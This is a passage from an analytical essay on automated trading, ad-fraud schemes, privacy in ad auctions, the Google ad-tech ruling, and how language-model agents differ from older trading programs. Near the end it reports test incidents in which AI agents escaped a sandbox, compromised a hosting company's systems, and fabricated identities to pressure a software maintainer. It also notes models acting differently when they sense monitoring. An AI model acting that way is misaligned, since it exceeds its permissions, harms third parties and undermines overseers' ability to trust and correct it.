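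The Flash Crash supports his point about a switch for the whole market. When market makers' programs paused themselves in individual shares, the effect resembled an uncoordinated kill switch. People at those firms could still trade by hand, but they did not replace the missing orders quickly enough, and shares traded for a cent. The futures pause, by contrast, stopped trades but left every program connected, so buy orders could build up before trading resumed. This evidence gives regulators good reason to pause trading rather than disconnect traders' programs.

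Knight's case is a clear counterexample to Brunnermeier's objection for a single firm. The faulty router normally handled about 1% of trading in American shares, and other brokers could have taken over its customers' orders. Disconnecting it at 9:31 would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars and spared other traders the distorted prices. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the market the switch removes. It would carry some weight for one of the largest market makers, and more if many firms rented the same trading model from one supplier, because a fault in the model could require switching them all off together.

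Brunnermeier proposes splitting the market into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, the slow one would keep running, and regulators could temporarily let essential trading move to it. This would make a kill switch credible again. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice. He accepts that the split would make markets less efficient in normal times.

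The New York Stock Exchange had something similar in 2010. When a share's price moved too quickly, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a slower mode in which people on the trading floor could look for buyers. Other exchanges did not slow down, so brokers' programs could send orders to them instead, and some of those exchanges had hardly any bids left. How much this added to the crash is disputed, but it shows that a human fallback is weak if traders are free to bypass it. For the fallback to work, orders have to go to the slower exchange or at least wait for it, which is why the rule for single shares made every exchange pause together. Brunnermeier's version would also depend on how firmly regulators controlled the boundary.

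The Treasury market was also partly divided in 2014. HFT firms traded with banks on fast electronic platforms, while pension funds and other customers mostly dealt with the banks directly, often by phone or by asking for a quote. This division did not reliably protect customers, because the banks took their prices from the fast platforms and became cautious when those prices jumped. Separate venues can fail together if they rely on the same source of prices. To avoid this, people in the slow venue would need their own view of what a bond or share is worth, and the confidence to trade on it when the fast market showed a different price.

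Brunnermeier's own argument casts doubt on that confidence. He expects human traders to hold back when they cannot explain why AI traders have moved a price, and the fallback would consist of those same human traders. They might do better in a slower venue of their own, where programs they don't understand would cause fewer of the price moves. But they would also need customers in ordinary times, and a pension fund that can trade more cheaply in the fast venue has no reason to pay for the slow one, even though it would want the slow one available when the fast one failed.

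## Lasting harms in automated advertising

Exchanges can pause share trading in a crash because the price shows that something is wrong, but an ad auction gives no such warning when a view is fake, a page is worthless or a reader's location goes to a stranger. Each sale costs someone only a fraction of a cent, so the auctions continue and the losses can build up for years before anyone adds them up.

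### Views that nobody sees

In ad fraud, programs sell ad views to other programs and no person sees the ads. Someone who buys shares can check afterwards that they own them, but an advertiser gets only a record that its ad was shown on a certain page to a certain kind of reader. A fraudster's software may have fabricated the entire record.

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, forged such records between September 2014 and December 2016, in a scheme that became known as Methbot. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, describes how it worked:

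1. Zhukov ran a company that posed as an ad network. Other networks paid it to place ads, mostly video ads, on websites.
2. He rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages.
3. The programs reported that the pages belonged to real publishers. They used the names of more than 6,000, including the *New York Times*.
4. They also imitated readers. They moved a mouse, scrolled, stopped videos midway and appeared to be signed in to Facebook.
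5. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of large American internet providers, so that the databases the industry relies on placed his servers in people's homes.

Victims of Zhukov's scheme paid more than $7 million. Assuming a price of one cent per video ad, that is more than 700 million sales, each too small to attract attention. White Ops, the security company that exposed the scheme in 2016, had estimated its income at $3 million to $5 million a day, so the total that prosecutors proved equals about two days of that estimated income. A federal court sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison.

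A later operation, 3ve, was harder to block because many of its internet addresses belonged to households whose computers it had infected. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) describes a network with up to 700,000 infected personal computers at a time. At its peak, it sent between 3 billion and 12 billion bid requests a day. This was a small percentage of the industry's total, and many of the requests may never have led to a charge.

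The investigators watched in secret while they assembled a coalition of ad platforms, security companies and law enforcement. If they had blocked the addresses they knew about, the operators would have found new ones. According to HUMAN (formerly White Ops), the largest of 3ve's three operations fell to almost nothing within 18 hours once the coalition acted. People could halt the fraud quickly, but only after a long investigation and with the help of companies that normally compete.

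Advertisers bear most of the cost of fraud. Publishers also lose when fraudsters use their names to take money the publishers might have earned. The companies in between have mixed motives, because an exchange that keeps a percentage of each sale earns as much from a fake view as from a real one, at least until an advertiser notices and demands a refund. Fraudsters used to risk little. Google and White Ops write that fraudsters who were discovered usually lost only their profits, which did not deter them from starting again.

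### Bots that announce themselves

The operators of Methbot and 3ve worked hard to make their bots look human. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, found ads going to undisguised bots. Adalytics, which analyses ad purchases for large brands, searched more than seven years of records from three services that crawl the web for purposes such as research and security, not to earn ad money. One belongs to HTTP Archive, a project that studies how web pages are built. Its bot normally identifies itself as a bot and works from known data centres, and its name has been on the ad industry's list of bots since 2013.

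These bots received ads from thousands of brands, including the US Navy, whose ads contained code that referred to a bot-avoidance service. Google's ad server sent ads to some bots that were running in Google's own data centres. A tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared ones 77% of the time.

Adalytics does not estimate how much money this wasted. It also warns that an outsider often can't tell which company made the mistake, since one vendor may identify a bot correctly and another may ignore the result. DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings inaccurate. DoubleVerify sells bot checks that run before and after an auction, and the later check can lead to a refund. An ad buyer told the trade publication AdExchanger that this defence holds only if every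 client pays for both checks. The buyer added that clients should stop paying for the first check if it doesn't work. A bot specialist quoted by AdExchanger blamed the technology rather than how clients used it.

Publishers can stop these sales too, and some do. When Adalytics posed as a declared bot, Reuters' site and several Arena Group sites blocked its visits and showed no ads, but several other large news sites did show ads. The Arena Group said that 25–30% of its visits, and sometimes more than 40%, come from bots or data centres. Publishers that block these visits give up income now to keep advertisers' trust later, which is harder when they are short of money.

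AI systems add to this traffic. Some of the brands that approached Adalytics had found that their ads were being served to AI companies' crawlers. Hosting and security companies estimate that bots make up roughly 40–50% of all web traffic, but these totals combine search engines, attackers and AI systems, so they do not measure how many ads AI agents receive.

Agents also make it harder to define a wasted view. The Media Rating Council, which accredits ad measurement, counts non-human traffic as invalid. Yet an agent that compares running shoes for someone who will buy a pair today may be worth more to the shoe company than most human readers, even if nobody sees the ad. If the agent works inside that person's browser, it may also use their cookies and internet address. A filter would then have far less evidence of automation than was available to the filters that missed HTTP Archive's bot.

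### Pages built for bidding programs

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites have human visitors, so bot filters don't catch them. Their owners buy visitors with clickbait ads on social networks and even on reputable news sites, then show them as many ads as possible around copied or generic articles. Suppose a visitor costs 3 cents and clicks through a slide show with 30 ads, each earning $2 per thousand views. The owner takes in 6 cents and makes a profit of 3 cents, even if the visitor leaves annoyed.

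Bidding programs buy ads on these pages because the pages do well on easily measured goals, such as low price and visibility. The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), from the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that ad views on them cost 25% less than others. The ads are usually visible, few of the visitors are bots, and videos often play to the end because they start automatically with the sound off. But the research company Jounce Media found that ads on MFA sites were at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale. If an advertiser pays three-quarters of the usual price for at most half the usual effect, each sale costs at least one and a half times as much.

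Staff who supervise the buying program may miss the problem even if they check the sites themselves, because many MFA sites show a clean page to someone who types in the address and one full of ads to someone who arrives through a paid link.

The ANA study matched records from buying platforms, selling platforms and verification companies. The records covered $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion ad views between September 2022 and January 2023. Sixty-seven advertisers wanted to take part, but only 21 could, because the others did not overcome the legal and other obstacles to seeing detailed records of their own purchases.

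In a study by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), made-for-advertising (MFA) sites accounted for 21% of ad views and 15% of spending. Their share of an individual advertiser's spending ranged from 0.13% to 42%. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, but 3,000 sites supplied 86% of all the views in the study. Before the ANA published its first results in June 2023, fewer than half of the media professionals in its survey knew about MFA sites, and only 8% of companies tracked them.

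### What buyers corrected

After the study, trade associations agreed on a definition of MFA sites, and many companies offered to block them. The blocking was not always reliable. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* still found ads on such a site in January 2024. But ANA (2025) put MFA sites at only 0.39% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, and ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) puts them at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The 2026 report attributes part of the continuing risk to "AI slop", low-quality material made cheaply with AI.

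The newer figures somewhat overstate the buyers' improvement, because 47.5% of the spending in early 2026 went to internet-connected television, which has no MFA sites. Without television, the MFA share would be about 2%, still far below the earlier 15%. This fall happened without a regulator. Buyers mainly had to change the limits on their programs, such as which sites a program may buy from. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase had already cut the number of sites that carried its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and its results did not get worse.

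Other kinds of waste have been more persistent. ANA divides each advertising dollar into three parts:

| Share of spending | 2023 | 2024 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and data costs | 29% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| Views that failed ANA's standards | 35% | 26.3% | 40.1% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Views that met them | 36% | 43.9% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 45.1% |

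To meet the standards, a view must be measurable, visible on screen, free of fraud and not on an MFA site. ANA (2026) calls the latest figure, 45.1%, a record. Yet at the end of 2025, when MFA sites had almost disappeared from the sample, the share was no better than in 2023. Most of the loss now comes from ads that never became visible and views that nobody could measure.

A low share does not mean that all the remaining spending is wasted, since fees pay for real services and a person may have seen an ad that nobody measured. But ANA's figures come from volunteers who inspect their records, and advertisers who don't inspect theirs are unlikely to do better. Among the volunteers, the better-performing group turned 52.3% of its spending into good views in the second quarter of 2026, and the weaker group only 31.1%.

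### What a bid request gives away

Advertisers can correct fraud and bad placements because these cost them money and they can eventually detect them. Readers lose privacy rather than money, and they can't find out when it happens. Under the OpenRTB standard, a bid request can include the reader's year of birth, gender, interests and IP address, as well as the phone's advertising identifier, latitude and longitude. The page's URL alone can be revealing if the article is about bankruptcy or HIV treatment.

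Every bidder gets the description, though only one wins the auction. The ad slot in the earlier example generated 240 requests for one sale, so nearly all the copies went to programs that bought nothing. An exchange's contracts may forbid losing bidders from keeping the data, but its staff can't see what happens on other companies' computers. Exchanges can cancel a mistaken share trade, and a seller can refund a fake ad view, but nobody can reliably retrieve location data that another company copied five years ago.

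In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Mobilewalla, a data broker, alleging that it had collected people's data from ad auctions even when it did not win, and had sold precise location data. Under the settlement, Mobilewalla may collect data from these auctions only to take part in them. The settlement binds only one of the companies that receive auction data, and it does not recover the data Mobilewalla's customers already had.

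In September 2018, campaigners complained to the British and Irish regulators that companies could not lawfully broadcast personal data without controlling who received it. Others soon filed similar complaints elsewhere in the EU. Britain's regulator agreed with much of the criticism in 2019, then paused its investigation when the pandemic began. Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into Google's ad exchange in 2019, and three years later the Irish Council for Civil Liberties went to court over the delay.

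IAB Europe, an industry association, sets the rules for the consent system behind many of the pop-ups in which European readers accept or refuse tracking. Software records the reader's choice as a string of characters and sends it with the bid request. In February 2022 the Belgian regulator decided that the system broke EU data protection law and fined IAB Europe €250,000. On appeal, a Brussels court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 that the string can be personal data and that IAB Europe shares responsibility for it.

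On 14 May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds, but it reached most of the same conclusions itself and kept the fine. It also held that IAB Europe is not jointly responsible for what companies later do with the data in ad auctions. Both sides claimed victory, with some reason. The judgment settled who is responsible for the record of a reader's consent, but it did not restrict the broadcast of readers' data to bidders.

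In 2023, IAB Europe tightened its rules to require companies using its consent system to have consent before personalising ads. Websites still show consent pop-ups, and ad auctions still broadcast readers' data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that browsers automatically send a reader's choice to websites. The proposal exempts media companies, so it would have the least effect on the news pages where many of these auctions take place.

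An exchange could send bidders much less data, because the fields that describe the reader are optional. But if a single exchange removed locations and identifiers, its bidders would probably pay less and publishers would favour its rivals. Regulators could bind all the exchanges at once, but they have found this difficult, partly because responsibility is divided. One body writes the standard, a publisher shows the consent pop-up, an exchange sends the request and dozens of companies receive it.

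### An auctioneer with its own bidders

Publishers also lose money when the company that runs an auction favours itself. In April 2025, in a case brought by the Justice Department and 17 states, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. She found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange, AdX, so that in practice a publisher that wanted live bids from AdX had to use Google's ad server.

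The ruling also covered Google's auction rules. Under First Look, Google's exchange could buy a view before its rivals could compete. Under Last Look, it knew the best rival price before it bid. If header bidding had produced a bid of $3.34, a buyer on Google's exchange could win with $3.35, and a rival who would have paid $3.50 could not respond. Google gave up Last Look in 2019, when it moved to first-price auctions. The case also included the Unified Pricing Rules, the change to minimum prices that publishers protested that year.

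According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, the court judged this conduct by its combined effect rather than rule by rule. AdX typically kept about 20% of a sale, or 80 cents of a $4 price per thousand views. Brinkema found that it could charge this much because it lacked competition.

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected the Justice Department's proposal to make Google sell AdX. PPC Land reports that she also rejected proposals to publish the code that makes the ad server's final choice and to make Google sell the rest of the server if other measures failed. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account, summarises her reasons: a break-up would be complex and burdensome, no buyer had committed to AdX, and rules on Google's conduct could achieve the same end. She also thought that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising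 anyway.

Google must instead let its exchange, AdX, bid live in rival ad servers and connect both products to Prebid, the header-bidding program. It must also give competitors the same auction data that its own exchange receives. The data-sharing rules do not apply to DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. Its buying tool for smaller advertisers may not steer bids toward AdX unless that serves the advertiser's goals. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, though the plaintiffs requested 15.

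The department called the result a significant victory, although it had lost on its main demand. In mid-September it was still considering its options, including an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion over its ad business in September 2025, has said, however, that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

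The Commission has the stronger argument on incentives. A sale would remove Google's reason to favour its own exchange. The American remedy leaves that reason in place and relies on outsiders to check programs that Google writes and can change. The plaintiffs presented evidence that Google devised new tactics when it dropped old ones, but Brinkema gave it little weight. However, her remedy spares publishers a disruptive sale of software they use every day, and it can take effect sooner.

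Publishers bore much of the cost, and few of them could leave. Google's staff could have changed the auction rules at any time, but the rules made the company money. Courts took years to order a change. Because the plaintiffs did not seek compensation for past losses, only publishers that survived long enough to use the improved access to bids are benefiting.

### The case for programmatic advertising

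Defenders can point out that ad auctions help fund articles, videos and other services that people use without a subscription, which matters most to readers who could not afford one. Despite its criticism, ANA credits automated advertising with supporting a wide range of publishers and good journalism. Live competition among bidders also gave publishers a better chance of a fair price than they had with the middlemen who used to buy their leftover space.

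Automation also opened the market to small advertisers. A shoe company with $1,000 to spend could never negotiate with hundreds of publishers, because the salespeople's time would cost more than the ads, but a program can buy a few views from each. But ANA warns that small and medium-sized companies are often the least able to deal with the system's complexity, so these new advertisers may also be overcharged the most.

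Automated ad programs record each view, whereas a company that buys a billboard may never learn who looked at it. These records allowed the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) to find the problem of made-for-advertising websites. In the ANA's latest benchmark, Kimberly-Clark used such records to cut its cost per good view by 31.4%. The records are weaker evidence of whether ads caused sales. If someone has already put shoes in an online basket, sees an ad for them and then buys them, the ad may get credit for a sale that would have happened anyway.

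In ANA's benchmark for the second quarter of 2026, invalid traffic accounted for only 0.1% of spending. Adalytics quotes forecasts that put worldwide losses from ad fraud at $50 billion or even $100 billion a year, though the history of Methbot is a good reason to distrust such totals. ANA's figure is also uncertain because it depends on verification companies recognising bots, and Adalytics found tools of that kind labelling bots as human. The 0.1% therefore covers only the fraud these tools detected in well-run campaigns, and the true rate is probably higher by an unknown amount.

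Most of these benefits are possible without the harms. JPMorgan Chase kept its results after it stopped advertising on most of the sites it had used, publishers can refuse to sell views to declared bots, and an exchange can run fair auctions. The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, because detailed data about readers may raise the price of a view and so help pay for the article. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled tracking cookies for some readers, and publishers' income from those readers fell by 52% on average. In the same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti studied sales at a large American media company and found that a cookie raised income by only about 4%.

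Google's experiment probably overstates the cost of a general ban, since advertisers could move their money to readers who still had cookies. If nobody could be tracked, much of that money would have to go to untracked views or leave online advertising altogether. The other study covers only one company, so the cost to publishers could well be larger than 4%. The two estimates are too far apart to show how much free content would be at risk if exchanges stopped broadcasting personal data.

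## What language-model agents can do that trading and bidding programs cannot

Each program in the older markets, including those that failed, does a narrow job. Knight's router could send millions of unwanted orders, but it could not write to a supplier or sign a contract. Brunnermeier argues that handing decisions to an AI agent is more than a sophisticated form of algorithmic trading. This contradicts the third premise, that language-model agents add little that is new in kind to these older programs.

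A language-model agent differs in kind from a trading program if it takes over decisions that the older programs left to people, such as what a contract should cover or which strategy to try. If it only makes the same decisions in more places, the difference is one of degree. Some of the proposed differences are much more clearly differences in kind than others.

### Markets without a standard message

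Trading and bidding programs exchange messages in formats agreed in advance, such as limit orders and bid requests. Many deals don't fit a fixed format. If the shoe company wants to sponsor a publisher's marathon coverage, for example, the two sides have to settle where the logo goes, whether a rival brand may advertise on the same pages, and what happens if the city cancels the race. Staff do this by e-mail and phone because ad auctions have no fields for these terms. A language-model agent could write and answer the e-mails.

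Finance has many markets of this sort, including over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly instead of through an exchange. Adrian warns that the speed and automation of share trading may spread to these markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. The crashes described earlier suggest why. A price band needs a steady stream of recent trades, but a private loan might change hands twice a year at a price known only to the two parties. There is also no matching engine that could stop everyone at once. Agents for fifty lenders could all try to sell similar loans on the same afternoon before anyone outside noticed.

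But the slowness of these markets also protects them. In the flash crash, the fund company's program could sell so quickly because other traders' programs kept buying. A lender selling fifty loans has to persuade someone to buy each one, and a buyer who wants two days to read the documents slows the sales. That protection disappears if the buyer also has an agent that can read the documents in a minute and has authority to accept.

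Tomašev and colleagues describe two people's AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date and bargaining with the AI agent that rents it out. One assistant may give way in return for compensation, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. The researchers expect people to want such bargaining to get faster and faster, and call the result high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading.

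Negotiating agents can create an arms race like the one in trading. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, so each user gains from a better agent whatever the others do, and people with cheap agents may get worse deals. But a sniping race only decides who collects the $8, whereas negotiating agents can discover that one traveller cares about the beach and the other about the bus, and reach a deal that leaves both better off.

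Language-model agents differ in kind from trading and bidding programs when they bargain over terms. On a stock exchange, people settled long ago that traders compete on price and quantity. An agent that negotiates the marathon sponsorship chooses which terms to raise and which to concede, as the shoe company's staff do today. Agents may mostly be used for a simpler job, which is turning requests into orders for existing markets. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets, lists software that reads a customer's request in a chat or phone call and fills in a trade ticket. Older programs can then handle the trade, so this use is only a change of degree.

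### Devising a strategy as well as running it

In May 2026 the American brokerage app Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) gives the example of a trader who tests a "mean reversion" strategy on past prices and then trades with it. The strategy buys shares that have fallen unusually far and sells them when the price returns to its average. The customer can describe the idea in a sentence, and the agent can then write the code, fetch the prices, run the test and send the orders. In a trading firm, researchers, engineers and traders do this work.

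People still choose a trading model's data, what it should predict and when it is good enough to trade, even when the model learns a strategy that nobody wrote. The training process cannot look for a different kind of data. An agent can also make the choices that people make now, and can abandon an idea and start on another. FMSB treats this as a distant prospect for wholesale markets. It describes an autonomous investment strategy in which AI replaces all of a trading system's rule-based code, instead of single components.

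An agent that can easily test many trading strategies will find more that look profitable only by luck. Suppose a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of looking profitable on past prices. A trader who tests 10 independent worthless strategies has a 40% chance of at least one false success, and an agent that tests 1,000 will find about 50. If the agent reports only the best one, that strategy's record is almost worthless as evidence. Professional researchers correct for this by demanding stronger results when they have run more tests, but a customer cannot do so without knowing how many strategies the agent tried.

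For trading firms, this looks like a difference of degree, because they had automated much of the search for strategies before language models. The difference is larger for private investors. Someone who used to choose between shares and funds can now trade with an automated strategy without being able to read its code, so the program takes over both the strategy and most of the checking.

### Goals stated in words

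An older program optimizes an objective function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. The shoe company's automatic bidding uses one based on the number of sales, a budget and a target cost, so anyone can check afterwards how well the program did.

Robinhood's examples for agents are much looser. An investor who believes in AI companies can have an agent regularly move money toward the "strongest opportunities". The company also offers a credit card number that an agent can use up to a set limit. In its example, a pet owner asks for a durable, five-star dog toy costing no more than $30. The price limit is easy to check, but the agent has to work out what counts as durable and whether five stars from three reviewers are better than 4.8 from three thousand.

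Loosely worded instructions can be an advantage. In 2010 the fund company's program kept selling as prices collapsed because its instructions contained no minimum price. A human broker whose client wanted protection against losses would have seen that selling at any price defeated that purpose. A language-model agent might well have reached the same conclusion, since it is trained on human writing, which is full of such reasoning.

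The older programs can also be misaligned in both of the ways Brunnermeier describes. Outer misalignment occurs when the stated objective is a poor substitute for what people want, as with the bidding program that bought ten sales at $60 each while keeping the average at $40. Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a different objective from the one the designers specified. Brunnermeier's example is a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so the system may in effect learn to hold them whatever happens, even when rates rise. He thinks misalignment arises most naturally in systems that maximise an explicit score, whereas instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape what a language-model agent does.

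The stronger argument that agents differ in kind is the range of things a misdirected agent can do. A bidding model with a bad goal can only misprice ads. Brunnermeier describes two security tests in which agents went further than the testers intended. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models, while looking for solutions to a benchmark, had exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

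Both tests ran with some safeguards off, so these rates may not hold for a brokerage app. But no error could have made Knight's router invent a person, with or without safeguards. The third premise is weakest here, because a limit on order size or spending doesn't prevent actions that nobody thought to forbid.

Instructions in ordinary language also make it harder to tell who made a mistake. The person who chose a formula is usually at fault when it gives a bad result, but when an agent buys a flimsy dog toy, the customer may have been vague or the agent may have misread a clear request. Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but it disclaims responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions.

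### Understanding an agent's decisions

Brunnermeier treats agents as new mainly because of what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate how the other will respond in the situations that matter, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. This differs from asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other doesn't. Two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because one has better data, but both know what a rate rise is, and the better-informed trader could explain her view to the other.

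He illustrates this with Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The experts had all the information, since they could see the board and knew the rules, but they lacked the idea that made the move good. The asymmetry disappeared once they worked out that idea.

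The developers of learned trading models often cannot explain a particular trade. Brunnermeier argues that such opacity is necessary to fit this description but not sufficient, because the program must also understand the people it deals with. An erratic black box "understands nothing", and two trading programs that cannot read each other are equally uninformed. The program must also adapt, so that people can't simply rely on what it did before. Companies sold aspirin for about seven decades before anyone explained how it works, but doctors could still use it sensibly because its effects were stable and did not change in response to what the doctor did.

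Staff can learn what a network that predicts the next price from order data does by watching its results, even if they don't know how it works, but they have to check again each time they retrain it. Language models have a broader basis for predicting people, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, much of it from institutions that document and explain their actions. The gap between how well a model can predict people and how well they can predict the model might be greatest for a central bank, whose speeches, minutes and past decisions are all available as training data.

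An agent can also tell a customer in plain words why it sold a share, which a price-predicting network cannot do. Brunnermeier accepts that such reasoning can expose assumptions and help people find errors. But the explanation is another output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it accurately describes the computation that led to the sale, so it needs testing. If an agent writes that it sold because profits were falling, someone can present the same case with rising profits. If the agent still sells, its explanation was at best incomplete. A trading firm could run many such tests, but few private customers will. The tests also have limits, because in some experiments models have behaved differently when they had signs that someone was monitoring them.

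At the same conference, the economist Raghuram Rajan discussed the paper in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asking whether people are easier to explain than AI, or more reliable in pursuing the goals they are given. Banks have had trouble with both. Nick Leeson, whom Brunnermeier lists among the best-known rogue traders, deceived his employer, Barings, in the 1990s. Rajan also doubts that the contest will be between humans and AI, since people on both sides of a trade can use AI.

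He points out that finance already has protections that don't require anyone to understand the other party. Lenders ask for collateral, owners put their own capital at risk, and supervisors limit how much a firm may borrow. FMSB gives similar advice. It expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits, and recommends monitoring what the models do and keeping price limits and maximum order sizes outside the AI, so that they apply regardless of the model's output.

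These protections are convincing for an agent that trades shares, because its worst mistakes can be measured in money. If it can lose only the $1,000 in its account, the customer does not need to know how it makes decisions. They are less convincing for an agent that negotiates contracts, because no numerical limit would stop it from giving away a clause that the company later turns out to need.

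Asymmetric understanding is the most original of the proposed differences but also the least supported. One move in one Go match is weak evidence about markets, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Brunnermeier presents the idea as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the dangers.

### Too slow for the auction, fast enough for the office

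Agents are slower than the older programs, often much slower. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and an agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it acts. If a model produces 100 words a second, an agent that writes 300 words before sending an order takes three seconds. Races in London to trade on outdated offers often last about 10 millionths of a second, so 300,000 of them could take place one after another in that time. In a 200-millisecond ad auction, the model could write at most 20 words, even if messages took no time to travel.

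A bid is little more than a price, so a small language model might return one in time, but it would still have to be worth its cost. Suppose it costs a tenth of a cent to have a model read one bid request, and the shoe company wins one auction in ten. The company then spends 1 cent on the model for each ad it wins, while the ad itself costs only 0.4 cents. A specialised bidding model calculates the bid for far less. Language models will get faster and cheaper, but simpler programs can run on the same chips, so they will remain the better choice where an answer is worth very little or has to arrive first.

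This suggests that agents will mostly leave individual transactions to the older programs. Agents are better suited to the work people do now, such as writing a strategy in the morning for a fast program to run all day, adjusting a campaign's budget, reviewing yesterday's trades, or negotiating a deal that takes a week. Three seconds is very fast for that kind of work. An agent that read Knight's 97 warning e-mails before the market opened might have told someone about them, which no person did.

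If agents take over setting strategies and limits and deciding when to halt trading, they will compete with the staff who supervise the programs rather than with the programs. One agent could devise a strategy, a fast program could run it, and another agent could supervise the program. The number of trades made by machines could stay the same.

### Professional traders have been cautious

FMSB's February 2026 review, based on discussions with its member firms, found that firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger trading systems, for example to forecast a price or recommend a trading venue. Human traders can intervene, and the controls around the modules do not rely on AI. FMSB did not expect firms to hand this supervision to AI systems in the near term. As far as it knew, no firm was using generative AI, the category that includes language models, directly in trading. Firms were using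 language software for supporting tasks, such as drafting research reports or inferring a client's preferences from messages.

In a June speech for the Bank of England, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) gave much the same account. She said trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her evidence for current use was the FMSB review, so the speech does not independently confirm it. FMSB's members also have an interest in showing regulators that existing controls are enough. Still, firms that boast to recruits about their neural networks would have little reason to hide a successful trading agent from their own industry body, and the speed figures are a good reason not to use one for fast trading.

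Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve everything agents do, and thinks regulators may need more sophisticated ways to hold firms accountable. She also worries that agents will respond alike to the same news, a concern that calls for experiments.

### Private investors went first

Chmiel (2026) reports in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* that at least ten retail brokers and platform suppliers connected AI agents to customers' live accounts between January and June 2026. Hardly any such products existed a year earlier. Most of the connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A broker sets up access once, and customers can then attach whichever model they like.

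Brokers differ in how much an agent can do without the customer's approval. At Interactive Brokers, an agent can only draft orders, and the customer must approve each one. Public, another broker, has its own agent, which proposes a whole workflow, so the customer approves the strategy rather than each trade. Robinhood lets an agent trade without asking, using money the customer has put into a separate account. The customer receives a notice of every trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap.

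Brunnermeier explains why requiring customers to approve every order may do little for safety. People who have to approve too often start to approve everything, and they also approve blindly if they can't follow the agent's reasons. The customer is then legally responsible but has no real control. A limit on the account balance is cruder but still works when nobody is paying attention.

In late September, Robinhood added a simpler version for people without technical skills. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), the company opened it to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a "Loop", in which the agent checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions hold. Customers can cap the size of trades and ask to confirm each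 one.

Many Robinhood customers have tried the agents, but with little money. They had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July and more than 150,000 by late September, according to The Information. JRJ's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October results call, reports that the accounts held over $250 million. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion customers hold on the platform. It averages about $1,700 per account, or less if customers opened more accounts after September. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts mainly for research, and others had agents compete with each other or with the customers themselves.

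Running costs matter for accounts this small. If a Loop costs 10 cents in model fees each morning, it costs $25 over 250 trading days. That is about 1.5% of $1,700, which is more than many investment funds charge. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions, and the company is offering its cheapest model free until the end of the year.

Roberts' article reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which seems far too many for accounts of this size. If these were trades, each account would make about 200 a day, and the total would be more than a quarter of the 112 million daily trades in all US-listed shares in 2025. The figure more likely includes every request an agent sends, even price checks. Message counts overstated activity in the older markets in the same way.

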